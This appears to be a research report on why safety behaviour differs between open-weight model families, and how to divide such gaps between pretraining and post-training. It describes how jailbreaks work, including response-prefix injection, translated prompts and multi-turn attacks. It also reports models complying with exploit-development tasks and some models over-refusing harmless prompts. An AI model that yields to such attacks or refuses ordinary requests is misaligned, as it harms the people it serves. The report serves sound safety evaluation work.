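# Pretraining data or post-training: finding the cause of safety differences between open-weight model families

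## How an open-weight model acquires its safety behaviour

An open-weight language model has publicly available parameters (the numbers it learns during training), so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Developers usually release these models in families, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo. Models of about the same size from different families can respond very differently to harmful requests. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested several assistants on 2,000 harmful prompts written to get past a model's refusals. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B refused 66.4% of them, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 13.4%.

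Open-weight model families may differ in safety because they learned language from different text, or because their developers later trained them in different ways to decline harmful requests. These causes are hard to separate because safety behaviour builds up over several stages and most developers release only the final models. Olmo 3 is an exception, so its training is convenient to follow from start to finish.

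### The making of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The figures below are for the smaller one.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% of the corpus is web pages and 14% is academic PDFs, with code and mathematics making up nearly all the rest. The team filtered out spam, adult sites, near-copies and non-English web pages. To decide how much of each topic to include, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and kept the proportions that did best on a set of tests. The tests covered mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, but not safety.

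Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material. This includes 1.1 billion tokens of assistant-style text from the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an earlier post-training recipe from the same institute. Tülu 3 included safety prompts, so the model may have been trained on some refusals before its dedicated safety training began. Training on a further 50 billion tokens, many from long documents, completes the base model.

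Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The standard recipe, which *Tulu 3* (2024) traces to models like InstructGPT, is instruction tuning followed by training on preferences. Developers have since added more rounds and methods. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version built to answer directly, goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) twice, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning (RL).

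| Stage | Training material | Part labelled as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | no such category |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | no such category |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | no such category |
| SFT on reasoning | 2,268,468 prompts | 89,642 (4.0%) |
| SFT on direct answers | 2,152,112 prompts | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| DPO | 259,922 prompts | 26,671 (10.3%) |
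| RL | 171,950 prompts | no such category |

The institute published the data for each stage, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An investigator can therefore test the model before and after each stage.

In SFT the model learns to imitate example answers. For Olmo 3, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese developer, wrote the answers to the safety prompts in the reasoning round, so some of what Olmo 3 learned about refusing came from another model family. In DPO the model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour one. For many pairs, the team took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. This contrast reflects general quality, so the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is not necessarily the safer one. RL rewards the model for correct mathematics, working code, following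 instructions exactly, and chat answers that another model rates highly. The RL data has no safety category, so any effect on refusal is mostly a side effect.

The resulting assistant handles a harmful request quite differently from the base model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example: "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" A base model has only learned to continue text, so it might produce a list of saws, more questions like those on a home-improvement forum, or an angry reply about road safety. An instruct model treats the sentence as a request and either helps or declines.

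Assistants, unlike base models, receive their prompts inside a chat template, a fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used raw text for base models because they do not follow such templates. Olmo 3's developers tried putting the template's special markers into midtraining, but the model began to emit them in its answers. Its score on a school mathematics test fell from 49.43 to 0, largely because the scoring software could no longer read the answers, and the team left the markers out.

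Comparisons of base and instruct models need some care. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the final Instruct model 3.9% of the time. The other 61% of the base model's answers are probably not all refusals, because text that drifts off topic is also harmless.

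### Refusals, jailbreaks and how to count them

A refusal is a response that declines the request, such as "I can't help with damaging road signs." A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request so that a model complies when it would refuse the plain version. Setting a question about damaging stop signs inside a comedy sketch about bored teenagers would be a weak attempt at one. In Wei and colleagues' more formal definition, the attacker wants an on-topic answer to a prompt P and submits a modified prompt P′ to get it. They sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, such as when a model misreads P′ and answers off topic.

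Hundreds of thousands of responses are too many to read by hand, so evaluators use a judge, a classifier or language model that labels each one. A judge should label a reply unsafe if, for example, it lists the right saw for a steel post. Most of Olmo 3's safety tests use the classifier introduced in *WildGuard* (2024). Its training set of 86,759 items includes harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and disguised, with both refusals and compliant answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts for which the judge labels the response unsafe. Ettinger and colleagues report 1 − ASR, so that higher numbers are better.

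WildGuard labels whether a response is harmful and, separately, whether it is a refusal. Some of the Olmo 3 tests use the harm label and others use the refusal label. Suppose a model answers the stop-sign question by explaining how to ask the council to remove a sign. That response is harmless but is not a refusal, so it would pass a test scored on harm and count as a successful attack in a test scored on refusal.

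Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model declines a harmless request such as "How do I kill a frozen program on my laptop?" Evaluators need to measure it because a model that refuses everything would get an ASR of zero. In the Olmo 3 comparison, K2-V2 70B Instruct refused 99.6% of the disguised harmful prompts in the set of 2,000, but also about 94% of the harmless prompts written in the same style.

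### Four properties that share a name

People call a model "safe" for at least four reasons, and a family can do well on one and badly on another.

Refusing plain harmful requests is the behaviour that safety examples in post-training teach most directly. HarmBench, one of the test sets used for Olmo 3, tests it with 320 undisguised prompts.

On HarmBench, the judge rated 80.1% of Qwen 2.5 7B's responses and 86.3% of Granite 3.3 8B's as safe. When the prompts were disguised to jailbreak the models, the gap between them grew to 53 points. An investigator who tested only plain requests would have concluded that there was little difference to explain.

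Olmo 3 7B Instruct refused 69.1% of the same disguised prompts, slightly more than Granite, but its score should be discounted. The prompts come from the test portion of WildJailbreak, and Olmo 3's developers used other WildJailbreak prompts for safety training. They removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the remaining examples were still similar to the test prompts.

A model that never learned how to make a dangerous substance cannot explain it, however cleverly someone asks. The usual test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where a higher error rate counts as safer. Olmo 3 7B Instruct got 45.5% of the questions wrong, and Qwen 3 8B got 35.8% wrong. Pretraining is the obvious candidate for the cause because most factual knowledge comes from it, and some developers filter hazardous material out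 of the corpus for that reason. However, the test counts only clearly formatted answers as correct, so a model that is worse at formatting its answers looks safer.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and even benign fine-tuning, such as on school mathematics, can weaken refusal. Refusal erosion is the refusal rate before such training minus the rate after it, so a drop from 95% to 70% is an erosion of 25 percentage points. Two models could start with the same refusal rate and erode by very different amounts, and no test of the models as released would reveal the difference.

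These four properties may well have different origins, so a finding that one comes from pretraining or post-training should not be applied to the others without evidence.

### Why jailbreaks work

Most explanations of jailbreaks go back to two ideas from Wei and colleagues.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" identifies competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A jailbreak can exploit the conflict with a prompt that makes a refusal an unlikely piece of text, or one where refusing would disobey an instruction that looks harmless. The researchers tested this by replacing the part of the prompt that created the conflict with a neutral equivalent, and GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers.

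Their other idea, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does. Olmo 3's two rounds of SFT used about 49 billion tokens, compared with roughly 6 trillion for the base model, and safety prompts were only a small part of the SFT data. A model can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having seen a request in that form refused.

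Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts Wei and colleagues tested against the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2023. Those rates are out of date, but researchers still use the ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its experiments on mismatched generalization. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two ideas only as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers still do not understand well.

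Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, found a way to look for the effect inside a model. At each layer of the fine-tuned network they also ran the matching layer of the base model on the same input. They took the base layer's output as the pretraining part and the difference between the two outputs as the fine-tuning part. Adding each part up over all layers, at the last token of the prompt, gives the tuning contribution:

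TuCo = ‖fine-tuning part‖ / (‖pretraining part‖ + ‖fine-tuning part‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, so a TuCo of 0 would mean that fine-tuning added nothing. Three kinds of jailbreak lowered TuCo in seven open models, which means that a jailbroken assistant runs somewhat more like its base model. TuCo was also lower when the attack succeeded than when it failed.

The ratio can fall because its numerator shrinks or because its denominator grows, and the fine-tuning part includes everything post-training changed, most of which has nothing to do with safety. A lower ratio is therefore not enough to show that jailbreaks are a post-training problem, with attacks bypassing a thin safety layer.

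Both of the older ideas leave the cause of a safety difference ambiguous. If objectives compete, a family may be easy to jailbreak because its safety training is weak, or because its pretraining and instruction tuning strongly favour compliance. Coverage has the same ambiguity. If two families have identical, English-only safety data and differ only in that one base model learned Swahili in pretraining, a harmful request in Swahili might succeed against that model and get a confused reply from the other. Pretraining data would have caused the difference, but the obvious repair, adding refusals in Swahili, belongs to post-training, so knowing how to fix a gap is not enough to identify its cause.

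### What could cause a gap between families

That leaves four candidates.

Released model families may differ in their pretraining data, as in the Swahili example, but they also differ in architecture and training settings. In a comparison between them, "pretraining" therefore usually means everything that happened before post-training. Isolating the effect of the data requires models trained for that purpose.

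Model families may differ in their post-training recipes, and this alone can produce a large gap in safety behaviour. The Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B share a base model, so their pretraining is identical. Instruct refused 69.1% of the disguised harmful prompts, while Think, which reasons at length before it answers, refused 39.0%. This does not show that post-training explains the gap between Granite and Qwen.

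The cause may also be an interaction between pretraining and post-training, where the effect of the post-training recipe depends on the base model. If Swahili refusals were added to the safety data of both imaginary families, the model that can process Swahili would improve and the other would hardly change. In that case, there is no single correct figure for how much the recipe contributes.

Finally, two training runs on the same data produce different models, because training involves random choices such as the order in which the model sees the data. When Ettinger and colleagues midtrained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 twice with different random seeds, the two versions scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the same mathematics tests. Each released family almost always comes from a single pretraining run, so part of any gap between families may be due to chance.

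## Measuring the gap between families

Before dividing a safety gap among these four causes, an investigator has to establish that the gap is real and specify which aspect of safety it concerns. Open-weight families differ a great deal on most safety tests, but their ranking changes from test to test, and some apparent differences come from the method of measurement.

### Thirty-two models in one ranking

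*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) compares 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful prompts. Three sets consist of plain requests: AdvBench (520 prompts), the unsafe part of XSTest (200) and a subset of HarmBench (200). The other two, SORRY-Bench (9,236) and StrongREJECT (11,573), together cover 56 jailbreak techniques.

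The researchers then repeated the tests with four extra attacks. Two add misleading text to the end of the user's prompt, in a milder and a stronger version. The other two place the same text at the start of the model's response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can do this, because they control all the text that goes into it.

To rank the models, Li and colleagues took each model's worst result on each test set and averaged the five:

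score = average over the 5 test sets of (highest ASR under any attack setting)

A model with ASRs of 2%, 5% and 60% under three settings would count as 60% on that test set.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families, and GPT-OSS 20B was the safest single model. The least safe families were ByteDance's Seed-OSS, the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, and Mistral v0.3. The R1-distilled models are a family only because DeepSeek post-trained them all. DeepSeek started from Qwen and Llama models, so the family's low ranking cannot simply reflect a shared pretraining corpus.

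The worst-case rule has a large effect on this ranking. Text at the start of the response raised the average ASR by about 41 points when models answered directly and 35 points when they reasoned first. The same text in the prompt raised it by only 5 and 3 points. The ranking therefore mostly reflects resistance to one attack. That attack raised Seed-OSS 36B's ASR from 0.6% to 96.5%, so a model near the bottom of the table could look almost perfect on ordinary prompts.

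The rule also puts hybrid models, which can answer with or without reasoning, at a disadvantage. They went through the attacks in both modes, and taking the maximum over more settings can raise the result but not lower it. GPT-OSS came first despite this, but the extra mode may explain part of the difference between the hybrid Qwen3 models and the later single-mode ones.

Size does not explain the order, since Li and colleagues found no general relation between parameter count and ASR across the 32 models. The larger Gemma 3 model was safer than the smaller one, but larger models tended to do worse in GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and the R1-distilled group. These trends within families are weak evidence, because the study included only two sizes each of Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1.

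Release date is a slightly better predictor of safety. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than its 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. But GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS 36B and Huawei's own openPangu 7B, all from the second half of 2025, did worse than Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024.

Li and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect how much each company invested in safety and how mature its training methods are. That may well be right, but they did not measure investment. They also say the families' safety data and training methods are not directly comparable, so they draw no conclusion about architecture.

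### Models of similar size

Comparing models of similar size removes one difference between families, though many others remain. These are attack success rates (ASRs) on SORRY-Bench for three such pairs, with reasoning switched on and using the stronger version of each attack.

| Models compared | Attack text in the prompt | Attack text in the response |
|---|---|---|
| openPangu 7B and Qwen3 8B | 10.7% and 16.1% | 36.2% and 36.5% |
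| Seed-OSS 36B and Qwen3 32B | 10.4% and 22.5% | 43.8% and 39.1% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B and GLM-4.5-Air 106B | 5.8% and 12.9% | 10.5% and 39.0% |

Seed-OSS was much safer than Qwen3 32B under the first attack and somewhat less safe under the second. openPangu was safer than Qwen3 8B under the first attack, but the gap almost disappeared under the second. The last pair was the only one in which the same model was clearly safer under both attacks, and even that gap varied, from 7 points under one attack to 29 under the other.

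Models within a single family can also differ widely. When the attack text was in the response, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3-Next 80B were 29 points apart, while Qwen3 32B and Seed-OSS were only 5 points apart. "Qwen is safer than Seed" is therefore too vague a claim to investigate, and it needs to name two models and a test.

### How the order changes with language and wording

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight released models on the same kinds of harmful request in many languages. They took 200 HarmBench requests, replaced the words that made each one harmful with a blank, translated the templates to cover 60 languages, and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless words. In a template such as "How do I steal a ___ without anyone noticing?", "bicycle" would give a harmful request and "glance" a harmless one. The harmless versions test for over-refusal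 using prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones.

The researchers also put some of the harmful and harmless prompts inside jailbreaks. The table gives the ASR in the first three columns and the share of harmless prompts refused in the last two.

| Model | English | Translated | Jailbreak | Harmless, refused | Harmless in a jailbreak, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
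| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 31.8% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 13.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 16.6% | 4.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 26.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 31.8% | 10.2% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 30.9% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 25.1% | 8.7% |

An investigator who saw only the English column would try to explain why Olmo is safer than Llama, but would try to explain the opposite after seeing only the translated column. The ranking also reversed on a second set of 500 prompts in 44 languages, where Olmo went from 2.8% in English to 10.7% in translation and Llama went from 6.7% to 5.6%.

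Apertus v1.5 8B, a Swiss model, looks safe in the first two columns and much less safe in the third. The prompts in the jailbreak column were also in many languages, so its results don't isolate the effect of jailbreaks. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared these prompts with matched prompts without a jailbreak, the jailbreaks raised the ASR of the Apertus models and Llama but made no clear difference to Olmo or Qwen. Olmo's 16.6% is therefore probably mostly an effect of language.

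Small differences in the English column mean little. With 200 prompts, Gemma's 6.5% and Apertus 8B's 8.5% are 13 and 17 unsafe answers. A model with no unsafe answers in 200 could still have a true rate of about 1.5%.

GPT-OSS 20B had a low ASR, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless HarmBench variants and 45.1% of the harmless prompts in the second set. Qwen3.5 27B had almost the same ASR on HarmBench and refused only 3.5% of the harmless variants, so a low ASR does not require this much over-refusal. Qwen refused other harmless prompts more often, including 17.0% of those in the second set and 31.1% of those inside jailbreaks.

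Human experts who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. A careful person might therefore also refuse many of the prompts that GPT-OSS refused. GPT-OSS and Qwen do behave differently, but it is less certain how much of that difference is over-refusal.

Some evaluators combine the two kinds of error into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that averages refusal of harmful requests with compliance on harmless ones and gives refusal more weight. A single score helps someone choosing a model, but separate rates are better for finding causes, because a strict model and a discerning one could get similar scores for very different reasons.

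### An official test of GLM-5.2

The purpose stated in a prompt can matter as much as the language. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the model's weights on its own servers. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused on ten longer tasks that had no openly malicious framing, in which it worked as an agent to develop an exploit for a software flaw.

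This may explain a result that seems to conflict with CAISI's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks. Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, also helped with exploit development without objection in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most of the standard benchmarks use obviously harmful requests, so their results are weak evidence of how a family handles requests whose purpose is unclear.

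On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models tested and more often than the American ones. The first comparison is between models alone, but the second also reflects safeguards added to the American models. CAISI tested those models, which are closed, with their developers' additional safeguards on, including separate classifiers where the developer used them, while GLM-5.2 had no such safeguards.

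All these tests also omit attacks that spread a request over a conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), from Cisco, tested such attacks on eight open-weight models.

### Checks before calling a gap real

Rates from different publications are rarely comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. For example, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the version in HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite, gives models the harmful requests directly, while the original wraps them in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different judge. An investigator should therefore retest both families under the same conditions, then check for several faults that can remain even in a shared test.

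The judge is one possible source of error. Suppose that a share p of a model's responses are truly unsafe, that the judge catches a share s of these, and that it wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. The measured rate is then:

measured ASR = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose the judge flags a fraction s of compliant responses and a fraction f of refusals. If s and f are the same for both families, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (s − f), so it is smaller but the families stay in the same order. If the error rates differ between families, they can create a gap that doesn't exist. For example, if neither family ever complies, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of one family's refusals and 8% of the other's, the measured gap is 7 points. This could easily happen if one family refuses in a single sentence and the other discusses the request at length first.

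Li and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their own judge, Qwen3Guard, which sometimes flagged a model's reasoning about a harmful request even though the model went on to refuse. It labeled one refusal by GPT-OSS 20B "safe" about 80% of the time, "controversial" 10% and "unsafe" 10%. The team ran the judge nine times on each response and took the majority label. If the nine votes were independent, fewer than half would be "safe" in only about 2% of such cases, but voting can't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time.

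Both large comparisons used a judge related to one of the families being tested. One used Qwen3Guard, and the other used a safety model from the GPT-OSS family. Such a judge might classify harm the same way as the models it is related to. Neuwinger and colleagues relabeled 5,000 of the responses with two judges from another family, and their main results kept the same direction. For a particular pair of models, the best check is for people to label a few hundred responses from each and estimate s and f separately.

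Sampling settings can also create or hide a gap. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Li and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings, so Seed-OSS ran at a temperature of 1.1 and Qwen3-Next's reasoning version at 0.6. Neuwinger and colleagues always took the most likely token, which makes a test repeatable but misses a model that complies one time in ten.

According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the evaluation company Arena ran 735 harmful requests five times each on 15 open-weight models working as agents. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for the safest to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On average, 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries, compared with 68.3% for the MiniMax model. If every request had an independent 44.2% chance of succeeding on each MiniMax run, about 95%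 would have succeeded at least once. The actual figure was lower because the model complied with some requests nearly every time and with others almost never, so much of the variation comes from differences between prompts.

The chat template is worth checking because small changes to it can have large effects. In the Huawei study, the prompt and response attacks used the same text, placed on different sides of the template's markers. This difference in position alone changed ASR by more than 30 points on average. An evaluator who assembles one family's template incorrectly could accidentally produce a gap of similar size.

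System prompts, the standing instructions that come before the user's message, vary as well. In the Huawei study's examples, Llama was told to be a helpful assistant, while GPT-OSS was told that it was ChatGPT and how hard to reason. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a test with no system prompt. Default prompts show how each model behaves as its developer intended, while giving every model the same prompt makes it easier to attribute a difference to training. If the gap appears only with the default prompts, those prompts may be causing it.

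Turning on thinking mode can change which of two models scores as safer. On SORRY-Bench without the extra attacks, Qwen3 32B's ASR rose from 7.0% when it answered directly to 21.9% when it reasoned first, while GLM-4.5-Air's fell from 14.9% to 12.3%.

Part of Qwen's increase comes from the scoring rule, since Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. When only final answers are counted, Qwen's unsafe rate with reasoning was 13.3%. Of the increase of about 15 points, 6 came from unsafe answers and 9 from unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. Whether those 9 points belong in the gap depends on whether the user can read the reasoning, which is usually possible with open weights. A similar question arises with agents, because in 29.5% of cases in Arena's tests the model took an action before refusing.

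HarmBench and AdvBench have been public for years, so their prompts may also be in the training data. That could inflate a model's score, as training on WildJailbreak may have done for Olmo 3. Evaluators can check for this by rewording the prompts. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, paraphrases of the second prompt set succeeded more often than the main versions, by up to 3.7 points, but paraphrases of HarmBench did not. The HarmBench result is some evidence that the models had not memorized its prompts word for word, although most of the paraphrases were not in English.

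Using prompts that developers have never seen is safer. CAISI wrote its own for the refusal tests, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, also uses private prompts. But outsiders cannot check whether private prompts are sensible.

Finally, a weak model can look safe because it fails to give useful help. CAISI measured this by counting the relevant keywords in each answer. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a response that counts as a successful jailbreak may be little use to an attacker. The problem is worse in translation, where Llama's ASR was lower than in English. This could mean that Llama recognized the harm more often or that it wrote poorer answers. Testing the models on harmless tasks of similar difficulty in the same languages would help to distinguish between these explanations.

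Capability is unlikely to explain most safety differences between strong models. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported an R² of 0.097 between capability scores and resistance to jailbreaks, so a linear relationship with capability explains about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

### One gap that passes most of the checks

Neuwinger and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B, which are close in size, with the same prompts, judge and decoding method. In translation, Qwen's ASR was 0.4% on HarmBench and 0.3% on the second set, while Olmo's was 13.7% and 10.7%. The two models refused similar shares of the harmless HarmBench variants (3.5% for Qwen and 4.6% for Olmo), so Qwen's low ASR on HarmBench did not come from refusing everything. Poor language skills probably don't explain Olmo's higher ASR, since they would tend to make its harmful answers less useful and so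 lower the rate.

The cause of the gap is still unknown. Olmo 3's developers filtered non-English web pages out of the pretraining corpus, which suggests that pretraining is the cause, but a lack of non-English refusals in post-training could have had the same effect. The gap might also have been somewhat different if either model had been trained a second time. Neuwinger and colleagues lowered the ASR of a smaller Olmo model by training it on multilingual refusals, but this does not show that a lack of such refusals caused the gap.

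## Stating what share of a gap each stage causes

On translated requests, the gap between Qwen3.5 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B was about 13 percentage points. The share of that gap that comes from pretraining depends on how "share" is defined, and several reasonable definitions can give very different numbers. The definitions are easiest to compare by imagining two more models, one with Olmo's base model and Qwen's post-training, and one with Qwen's base model and Olmo's post-training.

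### Two base models and two recipes

Call the two families A and B, and let y(b, r) be the ASR of base model b after post-training recipe r. The released models are y(A, A) and y(B, B). These four ASRs are invented:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 10% | 40% |
| Base B | 15% | 50% |

The gap between the released models is 50 − 10 = 40 points. Each factor has two effects, depending on what the other factor is at the time:

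recipe effect on base b = y(b, B) − y(b, A)

base effect under recipe r = y(B, r) − y(A, r)

Switching from recipe A to recipe B adds 30 points on base A and 35 on base B. Switching from base A to base B adds 5 points under recipe A and 10 under recipe B. The interaction is the difference between a factor's two effects:

interaction = y(B, B) − y(A, B) − y(B, A) + y(A, A) = 50 − 40 − 15 + 10 = 5

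The formula gives the same 5 points whichever factor one starts from, so those points don't belong to either factor alone. The 40-point gap is made up of 5 points from the base, 30 from the recipe and 5 from the two together. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), an economics paper, notes that the traditional method gives this joint part to one factor or the other. Replacing the base first gives 5 points to the base and 35 to the recipe, while replacing the recipe first gives 10 to the base and 30 to the recipe.

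The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over both orders:

recipe's part = ½ × (30 + 35) = 32.5 points

base's part = ½ × (5 + 10) = 7.5 points

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses the same formula to explain why a lender's model accepts one applicant and declines another. With more than two factors, the formula averages over every order in which they could be replaced. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) builds a general decomposition framework on it. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends it because the parts in other decompositions often depend on the order and need not add up to the whole.

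By this measure the recipe causes 81% of the gap and the base 19%.

The 5-point interaction is mostly a result of measuring in percentage points. An ASR can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the same influence tends to move it less near the ends of the scale. Odds, p/(1 − p), avoid this problem. Recipe B multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 6.0 on base A and by 5.7 on base B. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the interaction is −0.06, compared with a recipe effect of about 1.8. The recipe's share of the gap is 80%, almost the same as in percentage points.

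### When the answer depends on the order

Now suppose that both mixed models have an ASR of 45%, while the released models stay at 10% and 50%. Replacing either factor in family A's model adds 35 points, and then replacing the other adds only 5. The Shapley value gives each factor 20 points, and the interaction is −30 points. Switching to log-odds doesn't remove the interaction this time, as it is −1.8 on that scale.

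An investigator who replaced the base first would report that pretraining caused 88% of the gap, while one who replaced the recipe first would report 13%. Both measurements would be correct, because Family A's safety in this example depends on having both its own base and its own recipe, and replacing either one removes most of it. The even split of 20 points each is a fair way to divide the gap, but no single replacement changes the ASR by 20 points.

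In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick tells us nothing about who contributed more.

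Large interactions also occur in real models. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using the same three methods on each. Two of the methods were ordinary SFT and ORPO, a preference method similar to DPO. These are four of their ASRs on StrongREJECT:

| | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 34.3% |

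The gap between Qwen with ORPO and Llama with SFT is 30.5 points. Llama is 26.9 points worse than Qwen under SFT but 2.6 points better under ORPO. The base model's share of the gap is therefore 88% if the base models are compared under SFT and −9% if they are compared under ORPO. The Shapley value averages these to 40%, which doesn't show the change of sign. The reversal could be chance, because the 95% intervals around the two ORPO figures overlap slightly. Even so, the base model clearly matters much more under SFT than under ORPO.

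Statisticians have the same problem when they compare groups of people. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) divided the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care into a part due to their condition on admission and a remainder. They did this for 139 subsets of patients, taking each sex in turn as the reference group. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a more flexible neural model. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level, but better models did not remove the problem. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting results for both reference groups, and they object to Shapley averages because averaging can hide a reversal.

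An investigator should publish all four attack success rates and the contributions calculated in both orders, and treat the Shapley value as a summary. It is also safer to report contributions in percentage points than as percentages of the gap. If the base adds 15 points and the recipe subtracts 13, the gap is 2 points and the "shares" are 750% and −650%.

An interaction also may not appear until a later training stage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made versions of a small Olmo base model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical SFT, the version that ended on ordinary web text and the version that ended on safety text refused harmful requests about equally often. Identical DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web version and 24.0 points in the safety version. The 8.2-point difference is an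 interaction between the base model and the DPO stage, and measuring refusals only after SFT would have missed it.

Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. Suppose each of the four ASRs varies independently across repeated training runs, with standard deviation σ. Each factor's Shapley value then has a standard deviation of σ, and the interaction has a standard deviation of 2σ. If σ is 3 points, the 32.5-point recipe effect in the invented example is more than ten times its standard deviation, but the 5-point interaction is smaller than its standard deviation of 6 points.

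Averaging n independent training runs in each cell divides both figures by √n. Repeating only the post-training takes less compute, but it doesn't average out the chance effects of each pretraining run, so the calculation counts them as part of the base model's effect.

### A large effect can explain none of the gap

Some methods estimate how much a training stage changed one model, not how much of the gap between two models it caused. Suppose two model families used the same post-training recipe, and it lowered the ASR of both by 50 points. Post-training would explain none of the gap between them, even though it would be the main reason either is safe.

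In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define the effect of a stage as the model's actual performance minus the performance it would have had without that stage's updates. They estimate this from records of the training run, without retraining the model. The possible error grows exponentially with the number of training steps between the stage and the end, so early stages such as pretraining are the hardest to assess. In a test with a three-stage image classifier, the correlation between the estimates and the results of actual retraining was 0.84 for the last stage and 0.55 for the first.

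Dividing the gap between two models among their training stages requires comparing a model with a version of itself that went through the other family's stage instead. Even a perfect estimate for each model would not be enough, because it would compare the model with a version that skipped the stage.

### Effects on a mean and shares of variance

So far, this report has measured gaps as differences between average ASRs. Researchers who test many models often report a share of variance instead, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The two measures can lead to conflicting conclusions from the same data.

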